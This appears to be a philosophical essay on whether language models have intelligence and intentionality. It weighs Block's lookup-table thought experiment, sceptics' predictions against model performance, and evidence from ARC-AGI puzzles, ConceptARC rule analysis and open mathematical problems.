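Ned Block used an imaginary machine to object to judging thought by behaviour. An hour-long Turing test allows only a finite number of conversations, because there are only so many keys and so much time to type. Suppose programmers list every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. After each of the judge's remarks, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and copies out the next line. It would do as well as a person whatever the judge typed, but Block concluded that the only intelligence it displayed was the programmers'.

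The philosopher Tim Maudlin raises the case of Block's machine in the discussion at Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. With a large enough lookup table, Block's machine could do any such task that involves only typing. If the machine isn't intelligent, the definition is wrong.

Language models can't work this way. By Choi's estimate, even a table for short conversations would need more entries than the universe has atoms. A large model has perhaps a trillion weights, so it has to use the same ones for every conversation. Someone could delete the table's answer to "What is 37 + 48?" without affecting its answer to "What is 38 + 48?", but changing the weights a model uses for one sum will usually affect others. The programmers also chose every line in the table, whereas nobody has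 chosen a model's answer in advance when it finds the fault in a program someone wrote this morning.

So a model must have more general ways of producing replies. These may not amount to thinking, since a system that retrieved and adapted fragments of text would also need far less space than a table. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be smaller than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

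Block's case shows that a system could behave well in every possible conversation of a given length without thinking. This is a problem for Dennett as well as for Turing, because the intentional stance would predict the table's replies very successfully. An interpretationist could accept that the table has beliefs, or dismiss the case because nobody could build such a table. She could also require that a believer's success not come from copying out decisions that others made for it. This last answer seems the most sensible, but it sets a condition on how the system works, not only on what it does.

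Functionalists already have such a condition. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the claim in *Nature* to functionalism. But functionalism defines mental states partly by their effects on one another, and the table has no beliefs that combine with desires to produce a decision. A functionalist therefore also needs to know, or have good reason to infer, something about how a system works internally.

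Block's machine does not make behaviour poor evidence of thought. Nobody will ever encounter such a machine, so when a real system can talk sensibly about any subject, we can rule out a giant table of replies as the explanation.

### Whether we already know how the machine does it

Feser objects to treating the matter as a question of evidence. He thinks that AI only simulates intelligence, and that this is a simple conceptual point, like the one about stage magic. He adds that the definition in *Nature* is circular if "cognitive tasks" just means tasks that require intelligence.

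Part of his objection is correct, and probability theory shows why. Let $T$ be the hypothesis that a model thinks, $S$ the hypothesis that it perfectly simulates thinking without doing any, and $E$ its behaviour. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E \mid S)}$$

The fraction on the left gives the odds after seeing the behaviour, and the first fraction on the right gives the odds before. A perfect simulation would behave just as a thinker would, so the last fraction is 1, and no number of examination results can change the odds. The same is true of one's neighbour, because the hypothesis that she perfectly simulates thought also predicts everything she does. People dismiss that hypothesis because she is the same kind of creature as they are, which is a reason to give it low odds from the start. The dispute about machines is therefore about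 the starting odds. Feser puts the odds that a machine thinks at zero, but to justify this he needs an argument such as Ross's or Searle's, neither of which is a simple conceptual point.

Maudlin makes a more moderate case. He argues that it isn't bias to treat a machine's fluent answers differently from a person's, because we know that engineers built the machine and that it didn't grow up or go to school. He compares this to fruit in a grocer's shop. A glance is normally enough to tell that the fruit grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if many people were making convincing imitations. He is right that the machine's origin is relevant. With fruit, though, everyone knows what distinguishes the real thing from an imitation, and anyone can cut it open to check.

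In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues are wrong to treat people and models as comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, and they have no alternative explanation that leaves out intelligence. But we know the operating principles of language models because people built them. Vannacci thinks these principles, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, sufficiently explain what the models do. Showing that a machine was intelligent would require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully explain its behaviour.

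It is hard to see how any physical system could meet this standard, because a complete account of its mechanism would always explain its behaviour. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail the standard too. Vannacci could answer that people would still count as intelligent, since the concept of intelligence comes from the human case. But then being explainable would count against machines and not against people, and he would need some other reason for the difference.

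Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, explains this mistake using the neuroscientist David Marr's idea that the same system can be described at several levels. For example, a person senses whether a room is too cold, her nervous system does this by comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and the cells work by physical and chemical processes. These descriptions can all be correct, so a correct account of a model's arithmetic doesn't rule out a correct account of its beliefs. Developers' detailed knowledge is also mostly limited to the arithmetic and the training procedure. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

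Knowing how developers train models does undermine the evidence from what models say about themselves. Models often talk about their feelings, and Shevlin points out that training on human writing would lead them to do so whether or not they had any. Claudius, a version of the model Claude that ran a vending business in its developer's offices, offered to deliver goods in person wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The training text is an obvious explanation for such self-descriptions, but a less obvious one when a model solves a problem that doesn't appear in that text.

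### From answering questions to having intentions

Chen and colleagues argue for intelligence. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. Their argument, somewhat shortened, runs:

1. ChatGPT understands questions and answers them.
2. Anything that reliably answers a variety of questions on a topic knows things about it, and whatever knows something also believes it.
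3. Answering a question is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
4. Anything with intentions has goals, and if it can choose actions to reach them, it can reason.
5. Therefore, ChatGPT has knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals, and can reason.

Cappelen and Dever defend step 1 as a plain observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers Paris. If it attributes a book to the wrong philosopher and the user corrects it, it acknowledges the mistake and revises its answer. People didn't need brain scans or a theory of belief to find out that others have minds, and they see no reason to proceed differently with ChatGPT. They say their argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, and they leave consciousness aside.

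The problem is that "answers" has a weak and a strong sense. A calculator answers "7 × 8" with "56", and nobody infers that it has intentions. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this weak sense, steps 2 and 3 don't apply to it. If "answers" means what a person does when she gives a stranger directions, step 1 already implies beliefs and intentions, and a sceptic will not accept it as an observation. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say ChatGPT answers questions. They can fairly say that its replies are far more varied and responsive than a calculator's, but a sceptic can accept this without saying that ChatGPT understands.

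The argument can also run in reverse. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that language models have no intentions. If they are right, step 3 implies that ChatGPT doesn't perform the action of answering a question. The choice between the two arguments depends on whether one is surer that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no intentions. Cappelen and Dever think everyday observations are more secure than philosophical theories. That seems right for people and animals, but Maudlin's fruit example gives a reason to be less confident in everyday observations of something new that people built to talk like them.

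They treat an action as strong evidence of an intention, without claiming that the connections between mental states are necessary truths. This makes the premises easier to believe but the conclusion less certain. If each of the three inferences, from answering to acting, from acting to intentions and from intentions to goals, had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain would have a chance of $0.9^3$, or about 73%. Also, experience of people and animals supports these connections, but they might not hold for a machine.

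Frankish credits ChatGPT with millions of beliefs but not with any wish to inform or advise anyone. Taking the intentional stance means ascribing to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and he thinks a language model has no needs. He proposes that it has a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, which involves producing replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear by human standards. He thinks a chess computer similarly wants to play chess, but not to enjoy itself or pass the time.

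But a system that wanted to inform people would say much the same things as one that wanted to play a game whose rules require informative replies. Frankish admits that people's talk alone would also fit the chat game, and that their other behaviour reveals their richer desires. He was writing about models that only produced text. Many models now run programs, search for information and check their own work, so an interpretationist has more behaviour to interpret than he did.

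### When the answers change

Cappelen and Dever call it a fallacy to infer from poor performance that something has no mind. Language models do make mistakes. In one of Frankish's trials, ChatGPT wrongly said that Balzac had married in Paris, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain more generally that models are sensitive to how a user frames a request. But small children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to call humans mindless for not remembering what happened 742 days ago. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) likewise predicts that AI will combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.

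This answer works well when a model is simply wrong. A model that always said Paris would have a false belief about Balzac. But if it says Paris when asked one way and Berdychiv when asked another, its answers form no steady pattern that either belief could explain. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states can say the model has the belief but something interfered with its expression. An interpretationist can't say this so easily, because she thinks having the belief *consists* in fitting the pattern.

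Some of the variation is harmless. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so one that gives Berdychiv a probability of 0.9 will answer the same question differently about one time in ten. That looks like a belief held with less than full confidence, and Shevlin suggests that belief in language models may come in degrees. Variation is worse when the answer changes systematically with wording that should make no difference. People's answers do this too. American pollsters found long ago that more people would "not allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them. The natural conclusion is that some people have no settled opinion about such speeches, not that they have no opinions at all. The same approach would work for models. One could ask a model in twenty different ways where Balzac married, including indirect questions like the one about Sally's trip, and ascribe the belief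 only if the answers agree.

Post-training also makes models more consistent. Shevlin describes models with only pre-training as unpredictable and prone to drift between voices or personalities. He compares their output to exquisite corpse, a Surrealist game in which each player adds to a drawing or sentence after seeing only a fragment of it, so the result has no single author. He thinks the comparison fits today's assistants less well, because they keep a fairly stable character while they search the web and respond to what users show them.

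On one view, the assistant is only a character that the model plays. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain the character's behavior. Shevlin argues that if nothing in the model has intentions, someone who holds this view must find another explanation of why it is so useful to treat the character as having them. The people who wrote the training text are part of that explanation, but they didn't write the assistant's responses.

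It may also be unclear whose beliefs these are. A contributor to Leiter Reports doubts that a language model is a definite thing that could be intelligent, since there seems to be no natural boundary between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or between two users' conversations with the same model. Frankish provisionally ascribes the beliefs to a physical copy of the model running on a server, and mentions single chat sessions as an alternative. An interpretationist can use both, ascribing a belief about Balzac to the model if every session gives the same answers about him, and ascribing goals that differ between sessions to the sessions themselves.

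## Whether a lack of intentionality would show in performance

Under Feser's reply to Chen and colleagues, a reader asked whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence, or whether the debate has "no practical relevance to any aspect of the physical world". Another reader, defending Feser, answered that his argument doesn't depend on how good the simulation gets, because a machine would not understand what it was doing however impressive it seemed. The exchange contains a dilemma for anyone who thinks that models lack original intentionality:

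1. Either the lack affects what models can do or it doesn't.
2. If it doesn't, it may be real, but it does not limit what models can do.
3. If it does, researchers can test for the effect, and a future model may turn out not to show it.

A sceptic can accept that lacking intentionality has no effect on a machine's behaviour and still hold that intentionality affects what people do. A motor boat can make the same crossing as a sailing boat, but the wind still moves the sailing boat. Similarly, a Chinese speaker may answer correctly because of understanding, even if the man in Searle's room can produce the same answers by another method. But a sceptic who takes this view can no longer say that machines will never replace a doctor or prove a new theorem. A third reader remarked that computers that could do any human job would have enormous consequences whether or not they were really intelligent.

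### Effects that are hard to detect

The lack might show only in reliability. Suppose a model without understanding answers as well as an expert, except that once in ten thousand questions it says something no expert would say. If the probability of such a failure is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent questions is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails on each question with probability $p = 1/10{,}000$, a test needs about $3/p$, or 30,000, questions to have a 95% chance of catching a failure, so a test of a few hundred would almost certainly miss the problem. But a job with a thousand steps, each with the same chance of going wrong, would fail about one time in ten.

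A lack of intentionality might show only in situations unlike anything in the training text. Researchers can test this, but published tests can enter the training text of later models, and researchers can't test situations they haven't thought of. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, predicted that a system trained only on the form of language would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Unless someone specifies the test beforehand, no result can refute the prediction, because its defenders can always say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough.

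A lack of intentionality might instead make learning slower. Millière and Buckner note that language models learn from orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters. If so, a trained model might match a person on familiar work but fall behind whenever it had to learn something from a few examples.

All these suggestions make the effect harder to measure, but they still imply that it exists. They also require a comparison with people, who make slips and do worse in unfamiliar situations too.

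### What each sceptic expects

Searle expected a lack of intentionality to make no difference to behaviour, although he maintained that a programmed computer has zero understanding, not even the partial understanding he had of German.

Feser's position is less clear. He says that programs get "tripped up" and reveal their lack of understanding when a word appears without its usual concept, or the concept without the word. For example, "love" can be a tennis score, and a poem can be about love without using the word. He expects such failures, but he also accepts that more data might remove them, so he doesn't treat any particular failure as unavoidable.

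In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the Berkeley philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted that computers would fall short because everyday understanding rests on bodily skill and a sense of what matters in a situation, which he argued nobody could write out as rules. His main target was the hand-written programs of the time, which proved hard to extend beyond narrow subjects. Language models learn from examples, so their success doesn't show that he was wrong about those programs.

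Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the boldest predictions. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they said they were going "one step further" than Searle by denying that a computer could even imitate human conversation. They argued that computers can only run mathematical models and that no such model fits conversation in general. People adjust their intentions as they talk and leave much of their meaning unspoken, and what they might say varies as widely as human culture, so Landgrebe and Smith concluded that no collection of recorded dialogues could be large enough to learn from. They still expected machines to manage stereotyped exchanges, such as booking a haircut.

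### Five predictions and their outcomes

| Date | Prediction | Models in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1637 | Descartes: no machine could give "an appropriately meaningful answer to whatever is said in its presence" | They converse on almost any subject and reliably pass short Turing tests |
| 2019 | Landgrebe and Smith: "most human interlocutors will notice that a machine has no intentions" | Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
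| 2019 | Landgrebe and Smith: reinforcement learning cannot produce convincing dialogue | Developers routinely use it to train chatbots |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: completing "Three plus five equals" is beyond "any pure LM" | They do such sums easily, and the best have reached gold-medal standard at mathematical olympiads |
| 2023 | Landgrebe and Smith: models do worse on inputs that their training data hardly covers | Nine models solved 85% of well-known riddles but 51% of altered ones |

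Descartes imagined a machine that might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cry out in pain if you touched it in another. He supposed that a machine would need a separate arrangement of parts for each response and could never have enough of them. A neural network avoids this problem by using the same weights for every reply. Descartes also gave a second sign: a machine might do some things better than people but would fail at others. This describes today's models rather well, although people's abilities are also uneven.

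A short Turing test is a fair test of Landgrebe and Smith's claim that most people would "rapidly sense" that something was wrong, though they could object that it doesn't cover the full range of conversation. GPT-4.5's success depended partly on its humanlike persona, but one success is enough to refute a claim that success is impossible.

Their claim that reinforcement learning faced a mathematical barrier in conversation failed because it assumed that nobody would find a usable automatic score. In this kind of training, a program tries many actions and learns from a score. They pointed out that a computer can score a game of Go automatically, but that a conversation has no winner. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce used the length of the conversation as its score, and they doubted that this would impress anyone. Developers later asked people to rank alternative answers and trained a second network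 to predict the rankings, which gave them an automatic score.

Bender and Koller tested a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights in December 2019. They had imagined an islander asking an octopus for help against a bear, so they prompted GPT-2 with a message saying that a bear was chasing them and they had only some sticks, and asking what to do. The output was "You're not going to get away with this!" They then put the request into a story in which a survivalist was about to give advice, and printed the first five continuations without selecting the best. In one, the survivalist recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. In another, he suggested holding the sticks overhead so that "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear". The advice was "Just hug it and die" when they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee.

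Bender and Koller also collected five continuations of "Three plus five equals" from GPT-2. Four gave the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other turned into a story without giving a number. Bender and Koller thought GPT-2 failed on the bear prompt because it didn't know what the words meant. They also held that arithmetic problems require a system to interpret language as being about something external, in this case numbers.

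Anyone can repeat these trials on a current chatbot, which will normally add the numbers correctly and give the sort of advice found in wildlife-safety leaflets. GPT-3 is a better test of the prediction about sums, because that prediction was about a "pure LM", a system trained only to predict text, and chatbots have also had post-training. OpenAI published GPT-3's results a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. GPT-3 had only pre-training, but when its prompt included worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, so the prediction was false.

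The trials were also weak evidence about GPT-2 itself. It was continuing a text, and a wrong sum or terrible advice can be a plausible continuation because characters in stories often produce both. A model may also have an ability that one prompt fails to bring out, so Bender and Koller would have needed to try several kinds of prompt before concluding that the ability was missing. In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had a colleague put 157 questions to GPT-3. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports two settings for nearly all of them, one that always chose the most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness. This was a more careful record of failures, but it covers only one model and doesn't show what later models cannot do.

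Bender and Koller's thought experiment about program code also implies a prediction, since they called it "ridiculous" to expect a model that had only read Java code to work out what a program would do. They thought programmers' tests could help a learner only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. Current models can often work through a short program and state its output without any special component for interpreting such tests. However, they have usually had further training on coding tasks, so they don't meet Bender and Koller's condition of learning from code alone.

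The 2023 prediction has been the most accurate. In *Why machines do not understand*, written after ChatGPT appeared, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) granted that language models make "very impressive language applications" and can be very convincing when a question resembles their training data. They expected models to do worse on other questions, inventing journal articles or even entire valleys in Switzerland. Performance did decline in this way on the altered riddles, at least in models answering without extended reasoning, though Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided it. But someone who thinks models have meaningful states would also expect them to know less about subjects that are rare in their training data.

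### The charge that sceptics keep retreating

In 1965 Dreyfus remarked that chess programs could not play even amateur chess, and two years later a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology beat him. AI enthusiasts have told similar stories ever since. *What Have We Even Been Doing This Whole Time?* (2026), an essay in the Catholic magazine Catholic Insight, presents an imaginary enthusiast who lists chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, translation, research and songwriting and concludes, "Don't bet on the side that just keeps retreating."

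The essay's imaginary sceptic replies that passing tests was never the criterion for being a person. A perfect forgery of the baseball player Pete Rose's signature, even one a machine copied molecule by molecule, is not his signature because he didn't write it. By the same reasoning, a machine doesn't become a person by passing a test, just as people remain persons when they fail one.

This is a good answer to the charge of retreat, but the example doesn't show that thinking is like a signature. A signature depends by definition on who wrote it. But a molecule-for-molecule copy of a door key is still a key, because it opens the door, and a copy of a sugar lump is still sugar. If the machine copied Pete Rose himself, most people would expect the copy to think. So the sceptic still needs an argument that thinking depends on something a machine can't have, no matter what it does.

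Whether a sceptic has retreated depends on what they said before the success. Searle hasn't, since he granted perfect performance in 1980. Landgrebe and Smith clearly have. In 2019 they based their case on machines' inability to converse, but in 2023 they argued that convincing output involves no meaning. They still make the larger claim that machines equal to human intelligence are mathematically impossible, and repeat it in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). When the book first came out, University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) responded to Elon Musk's forecast that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years with "not by 2025, not ever!" That prediction is hard to score because the two sides disagree about what would count as equalling human intelligence, and Chen and colleagues think machines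 have already done so.

Bender and Koller left open whether success at translation would count against their view. They discussed models that learn to translate from separate texts in each language, without examples of translations. If such models became as accurate as those trained on translations, they wrote, this would either seem to contradict their conclusion or show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because they published both readings beforehand, they could later choose the second without going back on what they wrote. But that choice would mean that success at translation had never been a test of their view.

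Probability theory limits how far a sceptic can use failures as evidence while disregarding successes. Let $L$ be the claim that a model lacks understanding and $F$ the event that it fails a certain test. Then

$$P(L) = P(F)\,P(L \mid F) + P(\text{not } F)\,P(L \mid \text{not } F)$$

Suppose a sceptic is 80% confident of $L$, thinks the model has a 70% chance of failing, and would become 90% confident if it failed. By the equation, her confidence must fall to about 57% if the model passes. If she would stay at 80% after a pass, she must also stay at 80% after a failure.

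Feser remarks that programs' mistakes reveal a lack of understanding. If he is certain on conceptual grounds that no program understands, mistakes can illustrate his view but can't add support to it. If mistakes do support his view, it should count against his view when programs stop making them. Searle avoids this difficulty because he never relied on mistakes.

### Whether any performance could establish intentionality

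In a letter of 1649, Descartes called speech the only certain sign of thought hidden in a body. A follower of Descartes who accepts that language models speak aptly must either credit them with thought or stop treating speech as a certain sign of it. The usual choice is the second, which also removes Descartes's reason for denying that animals think, namely that they cannot speak.

Researchers at Yale put a similar point to Searle. They said we know that other people understand only from how they behave, so we should also credit a computer with understanding if it behaves as well. Searle answered that his question was what we attribute to others when we say they have mental states, not how we know they have them. He thought we must be attributing more than computation and its output, since these could exist without the mental state.

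Searle separates what intentionality is from the evidence for it, but he still lets behaviour count as evidence. He conceded that a robot's behaviour could make it rational to credit the robot with intentionality, until we learned that it ran a formal program. Because of his Chinese Room argument, no performance by a machine known to run a program could persuade him, however good it was. For someone who rejects that argument, learning that the robot runs a program is not by itself a reason to stop crediting it with intentionality.

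By Ross's argument about quus, no finite record of answers from a machine or a person could show that a thought had exactly one meaning.

An interpretationist can say that a lack of intentionality would show in performance, because on that view a model has beliefs if attributing them to it predicts its behavior well enough. If a state's content instead depends on what training selected it to track, performance is not enough to settle the question. Two models could give identical answers even though training had selected their states to track different things, and those states would then differ in content.

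## How models do on unfamiliar puzzles and research mathematics

Performance can show whether a model finds and applies rules in cases unlike those it learned from, though it may not settle what the model's states are about. Most tests are poor evidence of this ability because the training text may contain the answers or something close to them. A model is less likely to be relying on recall when it solves new puzzles that their designers have kept private, or answers a mathematical question that nobody had answered before.

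### Finding a rule from a few examples

In 2019 Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 grid puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour. Here is a small puzzle of this kind, in which 0 is an empty cell:

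```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
3 3 0     0 0 0     0 2 2     0 0 0     0 0 0
0 0 0  →  0 0 0     5 5 0  →  5 5 0     0 8 8  →  ?
0 7 7     0 7 7     0 0 0     0 0 0     4 4 0
```

In both examples the upper bar disappears and the lower one stays. By the same rule, the 8s should disappear from the test grid and the 4s should stay.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, so he wanted a test on which practice would help little. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't solve the next, and each comes with only two or three examples, too few to train a system on. The rules draw only on what he calls core knowledge, such as objects, counting and basic geometry, which he considers close to innate in people. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, uses only results on unpublished puzzles when it reports the best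 scores.

Human scores on ARC-AGI-1 depend on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on its private puzzles, but people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most AI systems scored below 20% until 2024. After the 2024 competition, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with more computation.

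ARC-AGI-2 was meant to be harder for machines. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. People can therefore solve every puzzle in the set, though an ordinary person might not solve them all. The 2025 competition limited computing power, and its winner solved 24%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

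This steep rise may mean that models have become better at finding rules, or that developers have trained them on so many similar puzzles that new ones are no longer very new. In its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize warns that even a carefully built set of fixed puzzles becomes open to overfitting as developers gather training data aimed at it.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with 135 simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so it has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. It has to produce for itself the kind of informative examples that the designer chose in ARC-AGI-1.

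The scoring is unusual. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark compares the number of actions a model takes on a level, $a$, with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, $h$. The score for the level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

so a model that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A model could finish every level and still score only 50% overall if it took about 1.4 times as many actions as the person each time. A low score therefore doesn't show how many games a model failed to finish.

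| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two used for Astra's scores of 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing the model. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. On this second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the standard one.

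So the standard harness measures more than the ability to work out a game. A person who forgot everything except her notes after each move would also play badly, and the people who set the human baseline didn't have to play that way. When The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's own figure of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings of this kind, as long as they weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. ARC Prize still prefers the standard harness for comparing companies and thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with it.

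With the memory features, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, whom it hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. It had also predicted that models would go on needing more actions than people even in games they could finish, and that prediction failed. (This comparison uses the median player who completed each level, an easier standard than the second-best of ten.)

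As it played, Astra kept notes on objects and rules in its own compact notation, and wrote one plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". It was apparently treating two coloured mechanisms as things it could lengthen and shorten, though no one had told it they were mechanisms. This looks a good deal like forming a concept from a few instances and then using it.

It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond games of this type. Opus 5, unlike earlier models, finished development after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, where its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says these results are consistent with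 training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. The results may not hold for Astra, but a developer can prepare a model for a kind of game without seeing the private games. ARC Prize says that Astra's score doesn't make it a general intelligence, and that the games are much more tightly bounded than the real world.

### Right answers from unintended rules

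In the small puzzle above, both examples also fit a second rule, that the bar with the lower digit disappears. This rule would remove the 4s from the test grid and leave the 8s. If the lower digit had been on top in the test grid, both rules would have given the same answer, and nobody could have told from it which rule the solver had used.

ConceptARC is an easier set of puzzles, each built around one of 16 concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues used it in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* to examine the rules behind models' answers. They gave three models 480 test grids, once as digits and once as images, and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. They sorted the rules by hand into those the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in an unintended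 way, and those that didn't fit. They took people's rules from an earlier study.

| Solver | Right grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, digits | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, digits | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, digits | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% |
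| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

(The models in this table could run code. The human percentages leave out right answers whose rule was missing or unclear.)

In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear. A person and Claude both wrote that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and delete the first two, which fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. Another puzzle required finding which of several overlapping shapes was at the bottom. Claude picked the colour that filled the smallest proportion of the rectangle around it. This gives the right answer for every test grid, but it would fail if the bottom shape filled the largest proportion. On puzzles about overlapping shapes, 71% of the models' valid rules for grids of digits were unintended.

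With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40% of the test grids but got only 29% right, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got only 5.8% right. The models often misread the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, so their low scores partly reflect errors in visual perception.

The rules that models state probably reflect how they found their answers. The stated rule matched the finished grid in over 90% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong, and a rule made up afterwards would be unlikely to match wrong answers so well. The comparison with people is less certain. About 19% of people's right answers came with no usable rule. If all of those answers had relied on unintended rules, people's rate of using such rules would be 22%, slightly above o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true rate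 could well be higher than 4%. People also saw colours where the models saw digits, and nobody has checked whether people would exploit the digits too. A model also doesn't always solve a puzzle the same way. When Beger and colleagues ran a sample three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the test grids.

An unintended rule can still be an abstract one. "Delete the two smallest shapes" applies to any number of new grids, and a solver who reads digits has no obvious reason to ignore their order. As with Goodman's "grue", which rule seems simpler depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Beger and colleagues found that models often generalise differently from people, though they don't call the unintended rules mistakes. The difference matters when someone relies on a model to treat a new case as a person would.

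They also replaced the digits with symbols such as ? and @, which removed any numerical order. On ARC-AGI-1's public puzzles, GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%, averaged over two runs. Part of its score evidently depended on the digits. But it still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without them, so tricks with numbers can't account for most of its success there.

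Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, took another approach to the same problem with newer models. They wrote a generator that builds puzzles from a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as turning everything inside a rectangle green. It produced 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the original three, so an accidental pattern was less likely to work on all of them. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids but got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Models did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid and much worse on counting and ordering.

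If Qwen's successes had been spread randomly across the puzzles, it would have solved all ten grids for only about 1% of them ($0.635^{10}$). It solved more than that, so it did much better on some rules than on others, as one would expect if it had found some of them. Occasional slips also lower the score on the stricter measure. A solver who knew every rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would complete only about 60% of the puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so their results may not apply to a model like Astra.

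### Proofs of open problems

The best models now score near the top on many mathematical tests with known answers. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI says it started using more open problems because its models had saturated its existing mathematical benchmarks. In principle, the training text contains no solution to an open problem for a model to remember.

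It can be hard to know whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had retrieved existing papers that he had missed, which was still useful to mathematicians.

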